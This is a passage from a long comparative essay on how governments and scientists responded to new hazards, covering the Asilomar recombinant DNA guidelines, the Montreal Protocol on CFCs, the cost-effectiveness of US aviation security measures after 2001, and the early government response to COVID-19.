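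The rules do less well on the second test, whether a less burdensome measure would have worked nearly as well. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard, argued early on that bacteria burdened with foreign genes would lose out to wild ones. Specialists in infectious disease could have told the organisers much of this in 1975 if more of them had been present. The P4 requirement for human DNA was probably excessive by the middle of 1977, and it lasted another eighteen months. That was a real burden, but a small one by the standards of regulation, and NIH dropped the requirement for the right reason, new evidence.

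Susan Wright disputed that account of the reversal in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that competition from foreign laboratories and the hopes of the new biotechnology industry drove the loosening more than science did, and that summaries of the key meetings left out participants' doubts. Both accounts could be true. Commercial pressure was growing, and NIH did act before the best experiment was published. But even if NIH acted too quickly, decades of work in many thousands of laboratories have produced no epidemic from a recombinant organism, and an error of that kind would probably have been noticed.

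Critics of Asilomar's agenda have a stronger case. In the early 1970s the public debate about genetics was mostly about whether people should alter human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, traces how the focus moved between 1975 and 1977 to accidental release and who should regulate research. Shortly before the conference, a Wisconsin man named Kenneth Quade wrote to Berg that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the ethics and politics of genetic engineering, and asked what the conference would do about it. The organisers had left both that subject and biological weapons off the programme. Participants could agree in four days because the question had been narrowed to containment, which microbiologists knew how to handle, but this left the rest of the problem unsettled.

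Biological weapons were covered by a separate treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, the work of states, came into effect a month after Asilomar, which was the work of individual scientists. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, using the new genetics. The scientists' rules, which were backed by NIH funding, were better enforced than the convention.

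Historians and biologists met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, described three competing memories of the original meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight. The biologist Matthew Cobb (2025) wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that readers who use insulin should be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. By contrast, *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary article, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. Berg never quite settled the matter for himself, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens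 with his reluctance to say whether he regretted speaking out.

Other anniversary work looks beyond the conference. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines in the United States as well as Europe. *Asilomar Goes Underground* covers the Boston area after the alarm had passed. University scientists resented rules from city officials without technical training, but biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed the predictability of local laws. The number of local laws therefore grew as concern about the hazard fell, so it is a poor measure of alarm in this case.

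### CFCs: an easy ban, then a stall

CFCs were popular because they hardly react with anything. They do not burn or poison people, which suited them to refrigerators, spray cans, foams and the cleaning of electronics. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they drift for decades until some reach the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom can then go through the same two reactions many times:

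Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), gives it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then start again. One chlorine atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and eye damage. CFCs last for half a century or longer in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after production stopped. Molina and Rowland were warning about losses that nobody had yet observed.

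The industry disputed the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful, but argued against rules based on a hypothesis. But spray cans were an easy target. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, customers could see them, and other propellants and simple pumps worked about as well, often more cheaply. Many people stopped buying CFC sprays, the manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped the propellant in 1975, and Oregon banned CFC sprays the same year. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything that could reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere. The federal ban followed in March 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

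Then progress stopped. CFCs had no ready substitute in refrigerators, foams and solvents, so further limits would cost far more than the first. The EPA floated a cap on the remaining uses in 1980, and CFC makers and users formed an alliance to fight it. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, took office the next year. The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. As chemists corrected the rates of individual reactions, National Academy reports lowered their estimates of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16 percent in 1979 to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. These lower estimates could make an official's decision to wait in 1979 look justified. World production of the main CFCs had fallen for some years after 1974, but it was rising again by 1984.

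Diplomacy stalled too. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC sprays as they had done. The European Community, home to several large producers, preferred the cap on production capacity it had already adopted, which its factories were nowhere near reaching. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed its parties to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The delegates did agree to keep working on a protocol with controls, which they hoped to have by 1987.

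Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. NASA's satellites had recorded the low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The agency confirmed the ozone hole soon afterwards.

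The cause turned out to be the extreme cold. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds around Antarctica traps air so cold that clouds form even in the dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine and bromine from harmless forms into ones that destroy ozone once spring sunlight returns. Nobody knew this in 1985. Some scientists blamed air currents and others the solar cycle, until aircraft measurements in August and September 1987 settled the question.

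In September 1986, a year before that answer, the American industry alliance said it could support international limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont went further and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. The company had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. So the lack of substitutes, which the industry had used as an argument against regulation, was partly a result of not regulating. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a law that bound only American firms, especially since an environmental group had sued the EPA and won a deadline for the agency to decide on domestic rules.

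Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then to cut it by half by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

Three of the people who have studied the ozone treaty most closely disagree, to different degrees, with the view that the ozone hole was the focusing event that produced it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their talks because nobody could yet explain it. He presents the protocol as a precaution based on theory, won by diplomacy and American leadership. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the delegates could still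 have the hole in mind even though it was off the agenda. In her account, the hole changed which readings of uncertain models seemed reasonable, and made a precautionary argument persuasive that had failed a few years earlier. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to a large international assessment published in 1986. It showed governments in one authoritative document that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone losses, and activist officials in the US government used it well.

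The dates support Benedick and Parson on how the talks began, because the American lawsuit and the agreement in Vienna to aim for a protocol in 1987 both came before the ozone hole was reported. Litfin better explains why the talks succeeded. The industry and the European governments moved only after May 1985, and it is hard to believe that a 40 percent loss of ozone had no influence on them, even if they did not cite it. Without the hole, the most likely result seems to be a weaker protocol, perhaps a freeze, though this cannot be tested.

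The ozone hole's effect on what came after the treaty is much clearer. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs had caused the hole and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in June 1990 the parties replaced the treaty's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

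### How the protocol could tighten itself

The parties could move so fast because the drafters had included an adjustment procedure, which lets the parties tighten or loosen the limits on a listed substance at a regular meeting, without new ratification. Treaty changes normally bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification takes years. Under the adjustment procedure, the parties try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough (since 1990 it must include majorities of both developing and industrialised countries). The change binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance still requires an ordinary amendment. Panels of scientists and engineers must report at least every four years, so the parties have recent evidence and a regular schedule for decisions. They adjusted the limits six times between 1990 and 2007.

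The treaty's trade rules discouraged states from staying out. Parties could not buy CFCs from non-parties or, later, sell to them, and they restricted some products that contained the gases. Otherwise a factory could have moved to a country outside the treaty and shipped its output back. A state that stayed out lost most of the market, and its loss grew with each state that joined.

Poor countries needed a different incentive. China and India had small but fast-growing demand for refrigerators and no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had created. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, in which industrialised countries pay developing ones the extra cost of switching, such as converting a factory. Donors pledged $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, and both did. Every state eventually ratified the protocol.

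The economics of the ozone treaty were unusually good for the United States. The EPA's 1988 analysis, which Sunstein discusses in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), put American costs at $21 billion and benefits at $3,575 billion in 1985 dollars, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If only the United States had complied, the benefits would still have come to $1,373 billion. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, because they run to the year 2165 and give distant deaths considerable weight. But even a hundredth of the $3,575 billion would exceed the costs. Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than governments expected. Many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning altogether.

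The treaty has worked, though slowly. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, puts the phase-out of banned substances at nearly 99 percent. The latest complete *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is the 2022 edition, and the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. According to the 2022 projections, as reported by the UN's weather agency, the WMO, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

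A single year is a poor guide to this trend. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA and the UN's Ozone Secretariat attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds. NOAA's scientists estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

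The date by which the atmosphere's ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine are expected to return to their pre-1980 level has also slipped, from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the change came from better models and part from real emissions. The treaty's negotiators had exempted CFCs and similar gases used as feedstocks, which factories use up in making other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that the practice would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now put the leakage at about 3.6 percent, and feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, they estimate, it will delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Susan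 Solomon, a team member who helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s, told MIT that the feedstocks were "a bug in the system". The parties to the treaty have a procedure for correcting such a mistake, but they could not use it until somebody had measured the leaks.

The parties have also extended the treaty beyond its original purpose. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits the parties to cutting HFCs, and WMO expects it to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

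### Why the speeds differed

The most obvious difference is that the biologists who asked for the pause were restricting their own work. They lost time and scientific priority, but they also stood to gain from moderate rules, since the alternative might have been lawsuits, a hostile city council or a statute. With CFCs, the costs fell on companies that had not asked for limits, while the benefits went to everyone, mostly in the future. The spray-can ban was quick because it cost almost nothing. Limits on other uses came only in 1987 because those uses did not yet have cheap alternatives.

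How easily governments could control the activity mattered about as much. Only a small number of laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, most of them received NIH money, and NIH could attach conditions to its grants without asking Congress. No agency had similar power over CFCs, but a few chemical companies in a few countries made most of the world's supply, so a treaty among two dozen governments could be worth signing. An activity spread over thousands of small producers would have been harder to limit than either.

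Substitutes were easier to develop for recombinant DNA research than for CFCs. Most biologists could run the same experiment in a safer laboratory with a weaker bacterium, and a volunteer effort produced the first approved EK2 strain within months of the guidelines. Refrigerant makers needed years of chemistry and new factories, and had no reason to invest until they expected a rule. If governments had waited for substitutes to CFCs before regulating, they might have waited indefinitely. Obstruction explains only part of the delay, though, because engineers could not have replaced refrigerants immediately in 1978, and a sudden total ban would have been expensive and would have spoiled food and vaccines.

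Both sides could accept the first rules because the rules could be revised. NIH could rewrite its guidelines after a notice and a committee meeting, so cautious scientists could accept strict rules in 1976, knowing that they would not be stuck with them. At Montreal, the sceptical governments could accept a 50 percent cut because it was less than a ban, and the others knew that they could seek deeper cuts later. Making rules easy to revise is close to what Collingridge recommended for technologies whose effects nobody can foresee. Later revisions loosened the recombinant DNA rules as the danger came to look smaller and tightened the ozone rules as it came to look larger.

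The procedure alone did not do this. In both cases people were also assigned to study whether the limits were right, through feeding trials and mouse experiments for recombinant DNA and regular assessments for ozone. A rule that anyone may revise but nobody studies would probably stay unchanged, as the feedstock exemption did for decades. Not every rule that the alarm produced was open to revision in the same way. If Kennedy's bill had passed in 1977, undoing it would have required another act of Congress. Cambridge still requires permits for recombinant DNA work, under an ordinance that descends from the one its council passed that year.

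## Did aviation security overcorrect after 2001?

People who say that governments overcorrect often cite airport security. On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. By the spring of 2003 the US government had taken over passenger screening, started checking suitcases for explosives, put thousands of armed officers on flights and made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors. The response was abrupt, but whether it was excessive depends on which measure you consider, because the measures differed greatly in cost and in what they could prevent.

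### Warnings before 2001

On December 21, 1988, a bomb in an unaccompanied suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Less than two years later, Congress passed a law that told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to speed up the development of machines that detect explosives in baggage. The FAA certified the first one in 1994, but few airports used the machines. Before the 2001 attacks, only 5 percent of checked bags went through any screening, according to *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007). Effective screening of checked bags came thirteen years after the bombing.

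A second warning followed the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and eight days later President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore. Investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour in a tank, but the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security still described the threat well in its final report of February 1997. It warned that terrorists now had targets inside the United States and that some were willing to die. It asked for fingerprint checks for airport workers, about $100 million a year in federal money for security equipment, and a programme to raise the standard of screeners, possibly through licences and better training.

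Industry and government had argued for years over who should pay for security and how much inconvenience passengers would accept, and the Gore Commission did not end the argument. Aviation Week's *Gore Commission Weighs In On User Funding, Backs Off On Baggage Matching* reports that it backed away from requiring airlines to match every bag to a passenger on board. FlightGlobal reports that officials put almost all of the commission's recommendations into effect for international flights. They did much less for domestic flights, and all four planes hijacked in 2001 were on domestic routes.

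The best-documented neglect was in passenger screening. Airlines were responsible for checkpoints and hired contractors, usually cheap ones, to run them. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged more than 125 percent a year. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. In FAA tests, screeners missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, and the FAA stopped publishing the results after 1997. Its rule requiring screening companies to hold a certificate was two years late. The FAA also reported progress that had not happened, because in 1999 it ran more easy tests and fewer hard ones and then combined the scores. Two weeks after the attacks, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001) described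 another investigation, in which undercover agents with fake police badges got into secure areas at two airports.

Fixing the known weaknesses in aviation security, mainly in bomb detection and screening, might not have stopped the attacks. The hijackers seem to have relied on short knives, which the rules allowed on board. A computer system that the Gore Commission had supported flagged about half of the hijackers that morning, but the extra scrutiny applied only to their checked bags. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers, who in the past had usually wanted to land and negotiate. In the closest precedent, in December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet that French officials believed they meant to crash in Paris. Officials had therefore neglected a well-documented danger and then suffered an attack of a somewhat different kind.

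### The 2001 Act and later rules

President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the attacks. The Senate had voted unanimously for federal screeners, and the main opposition came from House members who wanted private companies to keep the work under federal supervision. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gave it a year to put federal employees at checkpoints in 429 airports, and required it to screen all checked baggage by the end of 2002.

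Blalock and colleagues report that about 16,200 private screeners worked at American airports before the attacks, and that the TSA had hired 56,000 people by the end of 2002. X-ray machine operators had received about 12 hours of training under the old system, and the TSA required more than 100. Blalock and colleagues put the cost of the agency's first two years at about $11.5 billion.

The FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit more than 6,000 planes with cockpit doors that could resist force and small-arms fire. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which places armed officers in plain clothes on flights, grew from 33 marshals to several thousand. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and screeners began asking passengers to take their shoes off. The TSA made this compulsory for everyone in August 2006. That month British police broke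 up a plot to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, and the United States banned liquids from the cabin. Six weeks later it allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres).

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

In 2008, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. They divided the yearly cost of each measure by the number of lives it could be expected to save. They assumed that without any new security, an attack like that of 2001, with 3,000 deaths, would happen every ten years, an average of 300 deaths a year.

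They then assumed that better intelligence and screening on the ground would stop half of these attacks. They divided the other half equally among resistance by passengers and crew, cockpit doors, and air marshals, so that each would cut the total risk by 16.67 percent if it were present on every flight. Marshals were on perhaps one flight in ten, so the reduction credited to them fell to 1.67 percent. The last row of the table uses the break-even formula from the first section, with each life valued at $10 million.

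| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost a year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Deaths a year without new security | 300 | 300 |
| Cut in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Break-even frequency of attacks | One in 125 years | Nearly two a year |

US regulators at the time generally accepted costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The Department of Transportation used $3 million. The cockpit doors cost well under that per life saved, and the air marshals cost far more.

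The percentages are educated guesses, and the equal division among the three measures on board is arbitrary, but most changes to them would not alter the conclusion. Doors would meet the $10 million limit if they cut the risk by 1.33 percent, whereas marshals would need to cut it by 30 percent. Even if no other measure worked, marshals would save 30 lives a year at $30 million each, because they would still be absent from nine flights in ten.

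Counting only lives leaves out the economic damage, which was huge in 2001. Suppose each attack cost $200 billion in lives and damage. Marshals would then break even if such an attack would otherwise happen about every four years, a rate that is hard to believe. A government might still keep them because it cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than an ordinary cost comparison allows. In later work, Stewart and Mueller found that a very risk-averse decision-maker might have about an even chance of keeping the marshals, but few government agencies are that risk-averse elsewhere.

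The doors also have a drawback that no estimate made in 2008 could have included. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the cockpit while the captain was out, and the reinforced door kept the captain from getting back in. The co-pilot flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. US airlines already required two people to be in the cockpit at all times, which reduces this danger. The doors still look worthwhile, but an inexpensive measure that blocks one kind of attack can make another kind easier.

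Passengers also changed their behaviour without any law requiring it. Those on United Flight 93 learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back, and the hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field before reaching their target. Passengers and crew also overpowered Reid. Attackers can no longer count on passengers to wait for rescue, and this change cost taxpayers nothing.

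### Checked bags and deaths on the road

Bombs in checked bags destroyed three large airliners between 1985 and 1989, so the case for searching bags did not depend on the 2001 attacks. Screening checked bags cost about $1.5 billion in 2003. To break even, it would have to prevent one bombing about every 17 years if a bombing costs $25 billion, the average Stewart and Mueller later assumed, or one every 20 months if a bombing costs $2.5 billion, their estimate for Lockerbie. Whether the screening is worth the money therefore depends mostly on how much fear and economic disruption a bombing would cause.

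Tighter security also inconvenienced passengers. Airports started screening bags at different times, which let Blalock and colleagues compare passenger numbers before and after screening began at each airport, using data from 1999 to 2003. Connecting passengers served as a control group because their bags were not screened where they changed planes. Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their trips by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports. The drop at those fifty airports was about 16 percent on trips of under 500 miles, where driving is easiest. The number of connecting passengers did not change, which makes it unlikely that local slumps explain the result. Replacing private screeners with federal ones had little effect on passenger numbers.

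The estimate of road deaths is rougher. A 6.3 percent drop meant about 3.2 million fewer trips in the last quarter of 2002, and each trip involved 2.7 flights on average. The same economists had found in earlier work that every million fewer passengers boarding planes led to about 15 more deaths on the road. Multiplying these figures gives about 129 additional road deaths in three months.

This estimate is probably too high for that quarter. It applies the full drop to every airport, although more than 150 had not started screening bags by late November. The figure of 15 deaths also comes from the period when people avoided flying out of fear, and travellers put off by queues may have behaved differently. Blalock and colleagues expected the effect to fade as airports adapted, but could not measure how long it lasted. If the effect had continued at the same rate for a year, the screening would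 have had to stop about two bombings on the scale of Lockerbie to prevent more deaths than it caused.

A separate and better-known estimate concerns fear of flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal road crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for 1996 to 2000. Every month was above average. After allowing for a small rise that had begun before the attacks, he counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes and about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. Driving also increased, most of all on rural interstate highways, and both driving and fatal crashes returned to normal after a year.

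The security rules cannot account for most of these deaths, because the year Gigerenzer studied ended before most airports screened bags. His result does not rule out the later estimate, though, because an extra 43 deaths a month would be hard to detect in national figures that ordinarily varied by as much as 115 crashes from the monthly average.

Other researchers have disputed Gigerenzer's explanation. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) summarises the exchange. Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that American driving normally grew by about 2.9 percent a year, so its growth in late 2001 was not unusual. They found that road deaths had risen only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Driving per person had grown by about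 27 miles a month, compared with 10 in the same months of earlier years. Deaths rose where driving rose, and distance from New York did not predict them.

The reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the number of deaths is uncertain because nobody can observe what drivers would otherwise have done. The effect depends on the alternatives people have. After the Madrid bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of 2005, people made fewer journeys on the Underground and cycled more, and cycling casualties were about 15 percent higher than expected.

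### Checkpoints, shoes and liquids

The federal takeover of checkpoints addressed a real problem, since GAO had traced poor screening to low pay, inadequate training and high turnover. It is less clear how much screening improved. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Homeland Security inspector general's office had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the agency's acting head the same day. The inspector general blamed equipment and procedures as well as human error. In 2017 ABC reported a failure rate of roughly 80 percent in a new round of tests.

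These results do not show that screeners had become worse since 1987, when they missed 20 percent of test objects, because the old tests used standard items that were easier to find. There were also only seventy attempts, and the testers were trying to exploit weaknesses. But a determined attacker would try to exploit them too, and if a checkpoint misses most well-hidden weapons, what it catches is unlikely to justify its cost.

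Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, reached a similar conclusion. They assumed that an attempted bombing had a 15 percent chance of happening each year, that a successful one would cause a $25 billion loss, and that checkpoints cut the risk by 3.5 percent, which gives a benefit of about $131 million a year. They attributed $900 million of the $3.5 billion cost of checkpoints to stopping bombers, and the rest to stopping hijackers and deterring attacks. Checkpoints therefore returned about 15 cents for each dollar spent on stopping bombers. Air marshals returned 2 cents per dollar, and officers who watched passengers for suspicious behaviour returned 5 cents. GAO has found that people detect deception from behaviour barely better than by chance.

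Making passengers take off their shoes cost the government little but took up passengers' time. If two million people a day each lost a minute, and their time was worth $25 an hour, the rule cost about $300 million a year. By the same loss estimate, it would have been worthwhile if it prevented one bombing every 80 years or so. That is a low threshold, but many European airports did not require everyone to remove their shoes, and Stewart and Mueller's estimate of the risk was essentially the same either way. The rule was probably not worthwhile, because a cheaper alternative was available, such as checking only some people's shoes for traces of explosives.

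### The case for the measures

Defenders of the TSA argue that test results and arrest counts don't capture its main benefit, deterrence, because an attacker who stays at home leaves no record. Deterrence can sometimes be measured when attacks are frequent. Hijackers seized or tried to seize well over a hundred American planes between 1968 and 1972, and the FAA made airlines screen every passenger from January 1973. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. Abolishing checkpoints would therefore be a serious mistake. Stewart and Mueller's figure of 15 cents does not show otherwise, because they assumed a fixed rate of attempted bombings, and that rate would surely rise if anyone could carry a bomb aboard.

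The argument gives less support to the measures the government added after 2001. No terrorist has successfully attacked an American airliner since then, as one would expect if the measures worked. But hijackers had killed nobody within the United States for years before 2001 either, so one would also expect a quiet period if the measures did little. Stronger cockpit doors and alert passengers may explain the lack of attacks as well as checkpoints do. Some attackers may also have chosen other targets, such as trains, in which case airline security prevented fewer deaths overall than it did in the air.

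One defence of the added security is that it reassured the public. If people who are afraid to fly drive instead and some die on the road, a measure that reassures them saves lives even if it never stops a terrorist. In 2004 a poll publicised by a federal workers' union found that 59 percent of respondents felt safer with federal screeners. However, 63 percent of travellers in another survey said airport security was becoming more of a hassle, and baggage screening reduced air travel. Blalock and colleagues compared airports with one another, so they could not detect a nationwide gain in confidence. Reassurance may therefore have been valuable in the first year, when the extra road deaths Gigerenzer identified occurred. It is a poor reason to keep a measure for decades, since road deaths returned to normal within about a year.

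### Why the rules lasted

The TSA could have dropped the shoe rule without a new law, but kept it for almost nineteen years. Officials feared being blamed for the next attack. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that they also worried too much about how the public would react to relaxing measures that were not cost-effective. The agency had some reason to worry. In 2013 it planned to let passengers carry small pocketknives again, because reinforced cockpit doors had made them much less dangerous, but it abandoned the plan within months after flight attendants and members of Congress protested.

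The government relaxed the shoe rule for enrolled passengers long before it did so for everyone. PreCheck, which began in 2011, lets passengers who have passed a background check keep their shoes on and use faster lanes. Stewart and Mueller estimate that it saved $110 million in screening costs in 2016 and slightly improved security, because officers could concentrate on everyone else. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the shoe rule on July 8, 2025, citing better technology and other layers of security.

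The limit on liquids remained in place after the shoe rule ended, though Noem said that month that the size limit might change next. By then, Edinburgh and Birmingham airports had installed scanners that make three-dimensional images of bags, and they began allowing containers of up to two litres. The limit had a better justification than the shoe rule, because older X-ray machines could not reliably tell an explosive liquid from a drink, but that justification disappears as the new scanners spread.

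### Which measures were excessive?

Reinforced cockpit doors were well worth their cost on almost any assumption. Screening checked bags was a reasonable correction, though thirteen years late. Much of its avoidable burden came from the deadline. Congress gave the TSA about thirteen months, so most airports put the machines where passengers had to queue for them. By the end of 2003, only seven airports had avoided this inconvenience by building the machines into the baggage conveyor system. A slower rollout at lower-risk airports would probably have kept most of the benefit.

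Screeners were also overdue for better pay and training, but the government did not have to employ them itself. In most of the European countries GAO visited, private companies supplied the screeners and answered to the government or the airport. Five U.S. airports kept private screeners under federal supervision in 2002, so Congress could have allowed this more widely.

Air marshals on the scale of the past two decades, behaviour detection officers and compulsory shoe removal were overcorrections. The liquid limit was defensible at first but became less so as scanners improved. Most of the measures were sound or at least arguable, but the money was distributed badly. Air marshals cost more than twenty times as much each year as reinforced cockpit doors and, on Stewart and Mueller's figures, saved a tenth as many lives.

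## Did governments do too little or too much about COVID-19?

On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. Within four months the new disease, COVID-19, had reached nearly every country, and most governments had closed schools and told people to stay at home. The official death toll has since passed seven million, and the true toll is probably more than twice that. People accuse governments both of wasting the weeks when they might have contained the virus and of going too far afterwards. There is good evidence for both accusations, which concern different measures and different months.

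### Warnings before 2020

SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Governments responded by strengthening the International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). But reporting an outbreak did not guarantee a quick response. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, WHO did not declare an emergency until more than four months after laboratories confirmed the outbreak, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

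Governments also rehearsed for pandemics. In October 2016 British officials simulated an influenza pandemic, in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. President Obama's staff wrote a playbook for outbreaks the same year. In 2019 American officials ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans, and found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge. Yet that October the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their preparations for epidemics, put the United States first and Britain second.

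South Korea had learned more from experience. In 2015 a traveller brought in MERS, another coronavirus disease, and 38 people died. The country then changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Officials met test makers in late January 2020, approved the first COVID-19 test on February 4, and never imposed a national lockdown. This fits Wiener's argument that people neglect dangers they have no example of.

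### From the first reports to the first lockdowns

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and the Chinese government confirmed on January 20 that the disease spread between people. On January 24, doctors in Wuhan reported in *The Lancet* that six of 41 early hospital patients had died, so their paper is a reasonable choice for the credible warning. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest formal alarm, on January 30.

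Governments moved fast, judged by their first binding measures. China sealed off Wuhan on January 23, the United States barred most foreign travellers from China from February 2, and Britain let officials detain people who might be infected from February 10. But outside China these early measures did little to stop a virus that was already spreading, and the first effective measures came about six weeks later.

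The United States lost much of that time because it tested too few people to track the epidemic. In early February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent state laboratories a test with a faulty component, and it did not let them leave that component out until February 26. Many hospital and university laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency declaration meant that they first needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which relaxed this rule on February 29. Modellers at Columbia University later estimated that official figures included only 18 percent of American infections on March 15 and, because infections were growing faster than testing, fewer than 10 percent by March 30.

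Britain had better estimates but was slow to use them. On February 11 a team at Imperial College London published a first estimate that about 1 percent of infected people would die. The government's modelling advisers did not include such a figure in their consensus statement until after March 1. An Imperial modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the delay came partly from requiring comparable estimates from several independent teams. In a statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* (November 2025), the chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". She found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of people would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and that they relied on misleading assurances about the country's preparations.

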